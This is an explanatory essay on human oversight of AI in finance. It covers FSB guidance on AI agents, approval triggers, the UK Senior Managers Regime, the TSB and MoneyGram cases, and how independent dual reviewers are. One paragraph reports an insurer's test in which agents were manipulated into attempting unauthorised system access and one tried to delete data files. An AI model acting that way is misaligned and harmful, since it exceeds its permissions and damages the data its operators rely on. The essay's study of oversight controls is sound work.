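| Refusing a private person a €5,000 loan | Yes | If the score largely decides | Yes |
| Refusing a sole trader a business loan | Yes | If the score largely decides | No |
| Refusing a limited company a loan | No | Generally no | No |
| Blocking a private customer's payment as suspected fraud | No | Possibly, if the effect is serious enough | No |
| Closing a money-laundering alert | No | No | No |

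The rules protect the people a decision is about, so they do little for a money launderer's victims when the bank wrongly closes an alert about the launderer. They also barely cover the person who sets the alert thresholds on the money-laundering desk, whose choices affect more cases than any reviewer's. The EU's new money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, fills part of this gap. It requires meaningful human intervention when a bank uses AI to decide whether to accept or drop a customer, or how closely to check one. But an AI agent that closes an alert on an existing customer's payment may not be making any of those decisions.

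### Ability, authority and incentive

The Financial Stability Board has published the most detailed recent guidance on oversight in finance. Its draft of 10 June 2026 and final text of 15 October both list 12 voluntary practices for banks, insurers and other financial institutions. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), four concern governance across the whole organisation and eight concern managing AI systems from selection to use. Firms can adapt the practices to their size and the risks of their activities.

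The draft contains a useful test. Oversight is meaningful, according to the FSB, if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Otherwise it is nominal. The test separates failures that look alike from outside:

- TD Bank's analysts had the ability to see that payments were escaping the software, but no authority to change its rules.
- The students in Switzerland had authority to change the model's predictions, but lacked the information to improve them.
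- The loan officer who suspected a mistake had both ability and authority, but would have personally lost by using them.

The AI Act covers reviewers' ability and authority but not their incentives. The draft goes further by suggesting that firms judge reviewers by measures that reward good oversight decisions. An insurer that followed this advice could hardly judge a case manager by how closely patients' stays matched an algorithm's projection. But measuring quality takes a lot of work because somebody has to find out which decisions were right, whereas a computer can easily count closed cases.

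The draft also asks firms to track when people override an AI and to look for patterns. Firms should investigate reviewers who always approve, since these reviewers may be rubber-stamping. They should also investigate overrides that suggest the system is pursuing the wrong goals. Staff who monitor a system after launch should not be those who designed it. Before a firm buys a model, it should find out how far the design allows effective oversight and what oversight the vendor will provide when it issues updates.

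The draft also lists "contestability" as a form of oversight, which means that customers can appeal against an AI's output, for example when they suspect bias behind a refused loan. If a bank chose to follow this advice, its appeal process might be the only formal way, short of a lawsuit, for a limited company outside the EU's consumer and data protection rules to challenge a refusal.

### Approval triggers for agents

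The draft recommends stricter controls on AI agents. Firms should define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval. For payments, especially those that use customers' money, they could require human approval or dual authorisation (approval by two people) above a certain value. They could also bar agents from the payment system, so that a person has to execute each transaction. Firms should record the steps an agent takes and watch for any agent that opens databases it doesn't need for its task.

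The final version strengthened this part. CNA reports that the guidance now describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. Such triggers fit the FSB's decision to stop comparing agents to employees. A manager can rely on an experienced employee to ask when something seems odd, but the final text warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, so a firm should not rely on an agent to do the same.

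It is hard to set a trigger that catches the payments that need review without delaying many ordinary ones. If the invented bank required approval for payments above £10,000, the importer's £9,000 would go through without approval, and so would nine fraudulent payments of £9,000 each. A trigger for any first payment to a new supplier would catch the importer's payment at any amount, but would also delay many ordinary purchases. If the triggers stopped 1% of the 10,000 actions that the bank's 200 agents take each hour, the supervisor would receive 100 requests an hour and have time for only 60, leaving 320 waiting at the end of an eight-hour day. The supervisor could clear them all by spending 36 seconds on each request instead of a minute, but that would bring the reviews closer to rubber-stamping.

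The trigger also has to work when the agent fails. DIGIT describes a case from the final report in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. Such an agent can't be relied on to follow an instruction to ask first, so the software that blocks the deletion has to be outside the agent's control.

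Since the guidance is voluntary, its effect depends on whether boards and supervisors adopt it. The draft "strongly encouraged" boards to refer to it. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists comments from bankers' and insurers' associations, among others. The GFMA (2026), which represents financial market firms, wanted the practices to stay principles-based rather than prescriptive. Their concern is reasonable, because the right trigger for a bank that uses AI to sort documents would be wrong for one that uses it to move money. But a firm can more easily claim to have met a principle such as "effective oversight" than a rule about payments to new suppliers.

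### Other financial regulators

The European Banking Authority has mostly relied on existing law. Under its lending guidelines, which have applied since June 2021, lenders should already understand the automated models they use and guard against bias. In November 2025 the authority compared the AI Act with EU banking rules, found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. A bank may therefore be able to meet some of its duties under both sets of rules at once. For instance, a bank that complies with the financial rules on internal governance also fulfils its duty under the AI Act to monitor a high-risk system.

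A committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India recommended in August 2025 that financial firms keep people overseeing autonomous AI, especially where the risk is medium or high. Like the FSB's practices, this recommendation is not binding. In the UK, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published in November 2026, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Including technology providers and platforms makes sense if a customer's AI agent may come from a company other than a bank.

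### Green's objection to oversight rules

All these rules assume that a person who has the right conditions will improve the outcome. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies, some of which restricted fully automated decisions, while others required that officials keep discretion over an algorithm's advice or that their involvement be meaningful. He argues roughly as follows:

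1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes and biases.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this.
3. The policies therefore give little protection.
4. They still make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because officials can say that a person has the final word.
5. When the algorithm causes harm, the blame can fall on that person instead of the agency that chose it or the company that built it.

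The last two steps explain why Green thinks that these rules, as well as being ineffective, can leave people worse off by legitimising systems that an agency should not use at all. The experiment in which people chose a model more often when they could adjust its predictions fits the fourth step, although it tested individuals, not governments. The fifth step resembles Elish's moral crumple zone.

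Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

A related charge is "humanwashing", the word Wilson and colleagues chose as their title. It means pointing to a person in the process to make an AI system look safer or more accountable than it is. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. The patients suing UnitedHealth in effect accuse it of humanwashing when they allege that the doctors who signed denials had to follow nH Predict. UnitedHealth denies the allegation. Green's objection is broader because it also applies to an agency that sincerely trusts its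 reviewers.

A badly drafted law can encourage humanwashing. If Article 22 applied only when no person took any part, the cheapest way for a lender to avoid it would be to hire a clerk to click "accept". The test of meaningful involvement and the SCHUFA judgment both make this less attractive. The consumer credit directive removes most of the incentive, because the borrower keeps the right to a review even if the lender adds a clerk.

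### Doubts among officials

Regulators have expressed some of the same doubts. The FSB wrote in its draft that "AI agents pose a distinct challenge for human oversight" (quoted in TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents*, 2026). The FSB warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to step in quickly. Mills had similar doubts about human oversight in general.

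The DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator that does not represent its policy, puts less weight on the person. It argues that the implications of agents depend on how capable they are, what they can access and how well the controls around them work. On this view, removing an agent's access to the payment system may achieve more than asking somebody to watch the agent.

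These officials still recommend human oversight. Their position is consistent if they think oversight works only in some conditions, but it means a bank can't satisfy them just by naming a reviewer.

### Replies to the critics

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be sound as well as subject to human oversight. Their providers must also manage risks, meet data quality standards, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. A bank that bought a badly flawed credit model could not excuse it by saying that a person reviewed its decisions. For credit scoring, this is a fairly good reply to Green's charge that oversight legitimises flawed systems. It doesn't help with fraud detection, where none of those duties apply.

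The evidence on whether people can oversee algorithms is also more mixed than Green suggests in the second step of the argument. Reviewers do well in some settings, particularly when they have information that the AI lacks. Green could accept this and still ask each organisation to show that its own reviewers work in such a setting.

A better reply is that the law requires review at the borrower's request, whereas Green's argument is strongest against routine review, where a person looks at every output and mistakes are rare. A borrower who asks for a review has usually noticed something wrong and can supply facts that were missing from the model's data. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants a year, 100 of them wrongly. If a fifth of the wrongly refused applicants and 2% of the other refused applicants ask for a review, an officer reviews 20 wrong refusals and 18 correct ones. More than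 half of the reviewed refusals are wrong, compared with a tenth of all refusals. At half an hour each, the 38 reviews take 19 hours a year, whereas reviewing every refusal would take 500.

This reply is limited because the other 80 wrongly refused applicants never ask for a review, and they may be the people who know least about their rights. The bank could reach them only by correcting the model, which would require treating each successful review as information about similar cases. If officers grant the loan and tell nobody, the review helps only that borrower.

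Review on request also has value apart from accuracy. Someone refused a loan may reasonably want to put their case to a person who can change the result, even if that person usually agrees with the model. Green's objection would still apply if the bank used this right to defend a model it knew was poor.

Financial regulators could use his demand for evidence before adoption more easily than the rest of his proposal. The FSB describes a large bank that developed a machine-learning model for its trading business, found in tests that it did not consistently beat the existing one, and postponed it, so no reviewer had to catch the model's mistakes in use. But the bank was testing for its own losses. It has less reason to look hard for mistakes that harm refused borrowers.

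Democratic approval would be harder to transfer, since the public doesn't normally vote on a private bank's lending software. A financial supervisor could stand in for the public by asking the bank to show, before launch, how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch and how many correct ones they override. Article 26 requires competent reviewers but not this evidence, so a bank could comply by documenting their training and authority without measuring their results.

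## Making named managers and officers accountable

When a regulator fines a bank for poor oversight, the shareholders pay, and the people who ran the system may lose nothing. A chief executive can then treat fines as a cost of growing quickly. UK law tries to prevent this with the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals personally accountable for parts of a financial firm. Mills thinks this accountability would be valuable in a technological arms race, when firms might be tempted to pursue growth above everything else.

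### How the Senior Managers Regime works

A firm divides responsibility for its business among senior managers, whom a regulator must approve. A Statement of Responsibilities sets out what each of them answers for. The firm must assign certain duties. According to the Bank of England, one of these is compliance with the rules on outsourcing.

If something goes wrong, the regulator can't penalise a manager just because their name is on the document. It has to show roughly three things:

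1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for that part of the business.
3. The manager did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably have been expected to take.

Separate conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their area complies with regulatory requirements, and a regulator can fine managers who break these conduct rules.

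Suppose the invented bank is in the UK and raises its alert threshold, so that it misses 200 suspicious transactions a month instead of 100. The accountable executive is not liable for each launderer who gets through, because even a good system misses some. But if the change left the bank's controls below the legal standard, and the executive had read monthly totals for three years without asking how many cases the system missed, a regulator could reasonably call that a failure. The person who set the threshold may be too junior to count as a senior manager, so the regime is meant to influence that decision through the executive.

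Several managers may be responsible for the same AI system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks a manager is unlikely to escape responsibility for AI in their own area by pointing to colleagues in charge of IT or risk.

### TSB's former chief information officer

One of the clearest examples of the regime in use involves outsourced technology, though not AI. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its services to a new computer platform. SABIS, an IT company belonging to TSB's Spanish owner, had built the platform with help from its own suppliers. The customers' data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking and all 550 branches had serious problems, some of which lasted for months.

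Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the migration and for the bank's relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had once run. Five years later, he was fined by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) faults him for accepting too easily that SABIS was ready. It attributes the technical problems mostly to configuration, capacity and coding, and does not accuse him of making those mistakes himself.

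About two weeks before the migration, SABIS sent TSB a letter expressing confidence in the platform. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied partly on confirmations that SABIS had received or expected from its suppliers. Those confirmations contained caveats. According to the PRA, both the letter and the confirmations were to some extent "statements of good intention or expectation" rather than statements about completed work. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims critically. He told colleagues in a memo that they could rely on the letter but did not explain why, and the board's papers did not include it.

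TSB had already moved a few services to the new platform and had run into problems each time. Abarca did not make sure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS in light of these problems.

The PRA set the fine at £116,600 and reduced it to £81,620 because Abarca settled. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings* reports that TSB itself had paid £48.65 million in fines to the two regulators and £32.7 million in compensation to customers.

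Abarca had real control over the migration, so he doesn't seem to have been in a moral crumple zone. He was instrumental in postponing it from November 2017, and the PRA accepts that he and the bank intended to wait until everything was ready. But because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view that his failings contributed to the disruption.

Under the reasoning in this case, a vendor's assurance that it has tested an AI model would not be enough, and the executive buying the model would have to ask what the tests covered and which remained unfinished. A contract that meets the PRA's outsourcing rules would not be enough either, because the suppliers' contracts in this case met them and the PRA rejected reliance on that fact. An executive may have less influence over a large AI developer than Abarca had over a sister company. If the developer won't answer, the reasonable step may be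 to restrict the model's use or not to buy it. If the vendor keeps updating the model, the executive would have to repeat the assessment, whereas TSB's migration happened once.

### Where Mills expects the regime to strain

Mills concludes that the regime works well for the operator, collaborator and consultant, although a consultant may have to challenge the AI effectively. Oversight is harder for an approver. It is hardest for an observer, because the firm may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

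Mills's table describes accountability as still "clear" for the observer, though harder to exercise. But in the main text he warns of a gap in which the regulator cannot tell who was actually responsible. Both can be true if "clear" means only that somebody's name is on the Statement of Responsibilities. At the invented bank with 200 agents, everyone knows which executive answers for them, but it is much less obvious what that executive should have done about a harmful action when the supervisor could check only 0.6% of the agents' actions.

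The regime may also strain earlier than Mills suggests. An analyst with five minutes for each alert formally decides every case, and so counts as a consultant, but may accept nearly everything the AI recommends. An executive who relied on that analyst would have a person in the loop but little real control. Mills bases his conclusion largely on the accounts of firms and other respondents, who had an interest in keeping a regime they already knew how to follow. None of the firms asked for a different model of accountability.

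Some of the strain may ease. Mills mentions that future models could be less opaque, and that better tools for testing them before and after launch could help managers take reasonable steps.

As Skadden notes, Mills doesn't propose a new Senior Management Function, a role that needs a regulator's approval. A bank might still want a head of AI, because someone who understands the models could ask vendors better questions. But if that person alone were responsible for AI, the head of lending might stop asking how the credit model treats seasonal businesses, and the head of AI would probably have no say over the loan officers' six-minute target. Leaving responsibility with the people who run each business line seems better, as long as they can get expert help.

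Mills instead reports that respondents wanted clearer guidance on what steps are reasonable. They said this would give firms more confidence to adopt autonomous AI, so their reasons were partly commercial.

### Guidance that leaves managers guessing

In January, before Mills reported, lawyers urged the FCA to clarify its guidance and fill gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings, according to *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026). In March, the FCA promised to publish examples of good and poor practice, as a parliamentary committee had recommended.

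Meanwhile the government was trying to make the regime cheaper. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation* (2025) reported that people valued the direct accountability of senior managers but complained about friction and administrative costs. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* (April 2026) set out the government's aim to halve the regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust. *Phase 1 SMCR Changes* (2026), a client note from the same month, explains that the FCA's first changes apply to banks and insurers as well as to firms that only the FCA regulates.

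Halving the burden needn't weaken the regime, because a firm can fill in fewer forms while its managers remain just as liable. But it may not save managers much work on AI, because a manager who doesn't know which steps a regulator will later consider reasonable has good reason to record everything.

The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October. It contains 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), and covers both AI that firms buy and AI they build. The FCA calls its examples illustrative and proposes no new rules.

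National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Other firms lacked a formal process for testing and approving uses of AI. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), some firms also did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. One firm did better by having an independent ethics panel review proposed uses before launch.

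The publication seems more useful to a firm than to a manager who wants to know their own exposure. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains that it explains little about what the regulator expects. He also links the use of AI to an accountability gap among senior managers (Rundle, 2026, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). The summary in National Law Review partly supports his complaint. It lists as good practice that senior managers take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks, seeking information and expertise where they need it, but gives little detail about what counts as a reasonable step.

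The FCA has a fair reason to avoid detail. If it told managers to review models every quarter, a manager might wait until March to deal with a fault discovered in January. A small insurer and a large bank also need different controls. But the FCA could be more specific without writing a checklist, for example by publishing invented cases in which a manager did or did not do enough. The notice about Abarca shows how useful this could be, because a manager can learn more from its account of the SABIS letter than from a general instruction to oversee suppliers.

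More guidance may follow. The Paypers reports that the FCA is building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work. The exception appears to be a proposed public service for financial guidance, so the FCA is probably still working on how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

### The MoneyGram case

Compliance officers face a particular difficulty because their job is to stop colleagues from doing profitable but harmful things. The best-known US case against a compliance officer is that of Thomas Haider, chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram until 2008. Fraudsters persuaded people to send them money through MoneyGram's outlets, and some outlets were suspected of helping.

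FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider in 2014, and the government sued to enforce it. His lawyers argued that the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, did not make individuals responsible for a company's failures, according to Thomson Reuters' *MoneyGram CCO temporary employment bar*. The judge disagreed, citing wording in the Act that allows penalties against individuals. In May 2017 Haider settled for $250,000 and agreed not to do compliance work for any money transmitter for three years (FinCEN, 2017). Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) described the penalty as apparently FinCEN's largest against an individual, and the case as its first for mismanaging a compliance programme.

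According to Mondaq's *CCO of Money Transfer Company Settles Case Involving AML Compliance Failures*, Haider acknowledged that he had let outlets stay open despite evidence of fraud, had not implemented a policy for closing high-risk outlets, and had set up the programme so that fraud reports did not reach the analysts who had to file suspicious activity reports.

The failure to pass on the reports is the easiest to blame on Haider, because he designed the arrangement that left the analysts unaware of frauds they could otherwise have reported. An executive who bought an AI monitor and gave it no access to customers' complaints would make a similar mistake.

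Haider's failure to close the outlets is harder to judge. Bethencourt writes in *US Treasury Department Settles with Former MoneyGram Compliance Chief* that, according to the settlement, Haider failed to overcome resistance from the sales division. If he could have closed an outlet despite the division's objections, he is responsible for not doing so. If the chief executive would have reversed his decision, Haider deserves less blame, though he could still have put his objection in writing or resigned. Because the case was settled, no trial examined how much power he really had.

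### Whether liability drives able people away

A common objection to cases like Haider's is that capable people will refuse compliance jobs if they can be ruined by somebody else's fraud. Whether they do should depend on how well regulators distinguish careful officers from careless ones.

Suppose a sanction costs an officer £1 million in fines and lost earnings (an invented figure). If a careful officer has a 0.2% chance of a sanction each year and a careless one has a 2% chance, the expected cost is £2,000 a year for the careful officer and £20,000 for the careless one. Liability then mainly discourages careless officers, whom a bank should not want. But if the regulator can't tell them apart and each has a 1% chance, both face an expected cost of £10,000 a year. The careful officer gains nothing from being careful, and probably has better offers elsewhere.

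The risk of personal liability also varies between employers. A compliance officer who joins a bank with outdated software and a long backlog may have to answer for the next failure, while a well-run bank offers the same work at less risk. If regulators don't allow for the condition of the system when the officer took over, personal liability could lead the best officers to choose well-run banks over the ones that need them most.

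Vague standards make this worse, because even careful people can't be confident they are safe. Clearer guidance on reasonable steps might therefore attract better people to these jobs without making the regime more lenient.

### American rules aimed mainly at the firm

Penalties on individuals, like Haider's, are exceptions in the US, where most of the duties discussed so far fall on the company. For example, FinCEN penalised TD Bank, and the SEC penalised Knight Capital.

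American regulators took a similar approach in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, meaning the risk of losses or bad decisions from a wrong or misused model. They asked banks to test models before and during use, including those bought from vendors, and to subject them to "effective challenge" by informed people who had not built them. According to the guidance, such challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The FSB's recent test of human oversight is very similar. The agencies expected a bank's board and senior managers to set up the framework for managing model risk, but they did not create a British-style duty under which a named manager could be fined for failing to take reasonable steps.

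The American approach addresses the model more directly. A bank that followed the guidance would have a good chance of discovering that its credit model misjudges seasonal firms, because someone independent would test the model. Under the UK regime, the regulator asks who should have made sure that such a test took place. A bank can follow both approaches, and a manager who had ordered independent tests and acted on the results would be in a strong position if the regulator later questioned what they had done.

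US law sometimes holds a specific officer responsible, and it required Knight's chief executive to certify the firm's trading controls. But naming an officer does not by itself give them the authority they need. TD's compliance officer, for example, had no direct authority over the monitoring system.

### What a named manager gains and loses

The main argument for naming people is that they will take more care if they have something to lose. The effect depends on the chance of a sanction as well as its size. Suppose a manager will get a £50,000 bonus for launching an AI system on time, and the system has a 10% chance of failing badly. If a regulator sanctions one manager in five after such failures, and a sanction costs the manager £500,000, the expected personal cost of launching is £10,000. The manager still has a financial incentive to launch, even if a failure would cost customers £20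 million. These figures are hypothetical, and most people would also care about the customers and their own reputation. But the example suggests that a badly designed bonus can undo much of the regime's effect.

Liability can also give managers more influence within a firm. A compliance officer who wants to delay a launch can tell the sales director, "I would be personally liable," which is harder to dismiss than a general worry about risk. Haider might have found it easier to close outlets if he could have made this argument in 2006. But the argument works only if the officer has the authority to stop the launch. If the chief executive can overrule the officer, liability gives the officer a reason to object but also lets the firm blame the officer if something goes wrong.

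Having to name somebody can also expose confusion over who does what before it causes harm. If the invented bank's lending and technology heads each thought the other checked the vendor's updates, writing their Statements of Responsibilities should reveal it. This works only if the statements describe real decisions, since "responsible for AI governance" would not settle who checks the updates.

The most serious danger is that managers collect evidence that they were careful without being careful. Suppose the executive at the invented bank orders a monthly check of 1,000 randomly chosen transactions that the system did not flag. Only about 100 of the 989,605 unflagged transactions are suspicious, so the check would find one roughly every ten months. The executive would have a file of clean results but would have learned almost nothing. If 60 of the 100 were among the 5,000 transactions that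 scored just below the threshold, checking 1,000 of those each month would find about 12 for the same work.

A regulator that only counted checks would consider the two executives equally careful. The PRA did better with Abarca by examining how far the supplier's letter could be relied on, but it did so after a very public failure. Ordinary supervision may be less thorough, and a manager may reasonably bet that it will be.

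Naming people can also punish those who lack control, which would move the moral crumple zone from the reviewer to the executive. The reasonable steps test should prevent this, because it depends on what a person in that position could have done. But if a vendor changes its model without notice, an executive may be able to do very little after launch. A regulator could still fault the decision to buy such a model. That seems fair only if the executive chose the model rather than recently inheriting it.

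### Evidence that such regimes change conduct

There is little good evidence on whether the regime makes managers behave better, and most of what exists is opinion. Firms told the Treasury and Mills that they value the regime, and most firms the PRA surveyed for a 2020 evaluation said it had improved behaviour. Their experience is some evidence, but few firms would tell their regulator that its rules had made no difference.

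Enforcement cases are too rare to show much either. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* described Abarca's fine as the first that the law firm knew of for an individual's conduct under the regime. The firm seems to have overlooked regulators' 2018 fine of Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, for trying to identify a whistleblower. Even counting that one, there had been very few fines in seven years. That could be because the regime had frightened managers into behaving well or because they had little to fear from it.

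Comparing banks with other financial firms would be more informative. The regime applied to banks from 2016 but to most other financial firms only from December 2019, so researchers could check whether misconduct fell at banks first. They would have to account for the many other rules that changed for banks after the financial crisis. The pandemic also began a few months after the extension, which makes the regime's effect on the other firms hard to isolate.

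None of this evidence concerns AI. According to The Paypers, the FCA plans to have firms report near misses as well as significant AI failures, and those reports may provide some evidence that does. If managers who had taken certain steps had fewer near misses, regulators would learn which steps are worth requiring. But a manager decides, or at least influences, what the firm calls a near miss, and a manager who fears a personal sanction has a reason to call it a routine fault.

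## Designing positions to limit harm

A manager who wants to prevent failures, not just defend their record afterwards, can change the positions around the system. Most of the measures for doing this are older than AI. Some are supported by experiments, and others are justified by accidents they would probably have prevented.

### Limits on what one person can change

Separation of duties means that no one person can build a model, approve it and change it once it is in use. It protects against mistakes and fraud. At the invented bank, a builder would propose a change, a tester would try it on data the builder hadn't chosen, and a third person would release it. The software would run only the approved version. Without that restriction, a researcher could alter a model after its approval, as prosecutors allege happened at Two Sigma.

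Dividing duties among three people causes delays, and a small firm may not have that many who understand the model. A bank can avoid the most dangerous delays by letting any one person stop the system or lower a payment limit, while requiring two people to restart it or raise the limit. The evidence for separating duties comes mostly from individual cases, which can't show how many frauds the practice prevents.

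Limits on access and transaction size reduce the harm a position can cause, even when nobody is paying attention. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after the payment was posted. Citigroup said the payment was too large to have gone through anyway, according to Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*. If so, a limit would have stopped the payment even if the third employee had missed the error too.

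People can evade a limit on single payments by splitting them, so the bank also needs a limit on the daily total. Mistaken payments are harder to limit because they may be no larger than legitimate ones. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send lenders about $7.8 million in interest on a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company. It also sent them about $894 million of principal, according to BTW Media. Large loan payments are often legitimate, so BTW Media suggests limits that depend on context, such as a check that the borrower has supplied the money. Revlon hadn't supplied the money for the principal, and Citibank paid it out of its own funds.

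The software's default made the mistake easier to make. The law firm Cadwalader explains that the system sent any payment outside the bank unless staff overrode the default. This was convenient because most payments went to outsiders. Keeping money inside the bank by default would have been safer, but staff would have had to release thousands of ordinary payments by hand.

### Why a second approver helps less than expected

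Citibank required three people to process the Revlon payment, one more than dual authorisation requires. A "maker" entered the payment, a "checker" verified it and an "approver" reviewed it last, but none of them noticed the error (Armstrong Teasdale, *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*). All three believed that filling in one field would keep the principal inside the bank, although the instructions required three fields. The final on-screen warning didn't show the total or indicate that principal would leave the bank. A court at first let lenders keep about $500 million, but that decision was later overturned (Dickinson Law, *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly*, 2022).

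Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But some errors are hard for everyone, so the misses are usually correlated. If m is the share that each reviewer misses and r is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if both always miss the same errors), then:

both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%, of errors. The second reviewer removes 12 percentage points of misses instead of 24, for the same salary. An error that one reviewer misses gets past the other 70% of the time.

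Adding a second reviewer can let more errors through if each reviewer relies on the other. If both became less careful and each missed 55% of errors, with the same correlation, about 43% of errors would get past both, compared with 40% for one careful reviewer.

Psychologists call the loss of effort in a group social loafing. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested for it by asking people to find the letter E in noisy images that imitated mammograms, one in ten of which contained an E. Some of the 60 participants in the first experiment worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second member of a pair and could not see their partner's results. The computers were not connected, so Cymek combined the pairs' results afterwards. People working alone found 40% of the Es, and pairs found 71%. Those who believed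 they had a partner searched about as long as those who worked alone.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a first inspector, who seemed very reliable until the last quarter of the test. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. Yet when the marks stopped appearing, pairs found 67% of the targets, while people working alone found 36%.

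These results are encouraging for dual authorisation, but the targets were letters in random places, so two people had little reason to miss the same ones. By contrast, a shell company's convincing papers may fool everyone who reads them. Cymek also cites two aviation studies in which pairs caught no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In an earlier experiment where people also had other tasks, the second checkers put in much less effort when they could see a reliable partner's ratings, and an analyst with a backlog is probably more like those checkers.

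### What makes two reviewers independent

Two reviewers are independent if whatever makes one miss an error doesn't make the other miss it too. They should form their opinions separately and, if possible, use different information. The employee who caught Citigroup's $81 trillion error noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, not with the payment itself. Citibank's three approvers weren't independent, because they shared a wrong belief about the software.

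A bank could use a second AI system as the other reviewer. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93, because their misses were only partly correlated. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also have increased with each added system.

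All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI in legal work, explains that omissions are hard to catch because nothing in an output points to what is absent, so a reviewer has to redo the work to find it. If the agent's summary leaves out that the importer's new supplier was founded last month, two analysts could read it carefully and both approve it, so one of them has to open the company register.

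An independent review can take almost as long as the original investigation. It makes sense for a few actions that affect many cases, such as changing a threshold, but would take too much time to do for every alert.

### Judging first, with enough time

Judging a case before seeing the agent's proposal guards against anchoring, and it reduced misses in Kunar's mammogram study. But it can make people resist good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 27 people who answered a question and then saw an AI give a different answer. The more confident they had been, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's answer, even after the analysis accounted for who was right.

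Judging first also uses up most of the time the agent was supposed to save, so the bank could reserve this step for a sample of alerts and for those where a mistake would do the most harm.

Protected time is a minimum review time for each case, which supervisors can't cut when the backlog grows. It guards against the fatigue described in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex. Its cost is mainly wages. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that an AI tool can save money even when people review every output if checking an output costs much less than producing it, but not if it costs nearly as much. For example, an analyst can quickly confirm that an agent copied an account number correctly, but confirming that a supplier is genuine takes about as long as investigating the supplier.

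The bank can also stop penalising mistaken overrides that had a reasonable basis. The loan officer's personal threshold for overriding would then fall from 73% to 20%, close to the 18% that would be best overall. The bank would still have to read the officer's reasons to avoid protecting careless overrides.

### Override records and planted cases

Monitoring overrides is useful only if the bank also finds out which ones were right. Suppose two analysts each review 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong, and each overrides 30, a rate of 3%. One corrects 18 errors and wrongly overrides 12 correct proposals, reducing the total number of errors from 20 to 14. The other corrects 3 errors and wrongly overrides 27 correct proposals, raising the total to 44.

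A senior analyst therefore has to reinvestigate samples of both overrides and agreements, which is expensive. The bank should also track the figures over time. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use risk scores, calls for more long-term studies of overrides and cites evidence that automated recommendations influenced decisions less as time passed.

Planted test cases avoid part of this cost because the bank already knows the right answers. They also give reviewers more to find when real errors are rare. Cymek notes that airports insert fake threats into X-ray images of baggage for this purpose. At the bank, the supervisor would mix invented laundering cases into the analysts' queue and remove them before anyone sent a report to the authorities.

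An analyst who catches all 30 planted cases could still have a miss rate of several percent. If the analyst's true miss rate on such cases were 10%, the chance of catching 30 in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A perfect score therefore lets the bank rule out, at 95% confidence, a miss rate above about 10%, but not one of 5% or 8%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 planted cases without a miss.

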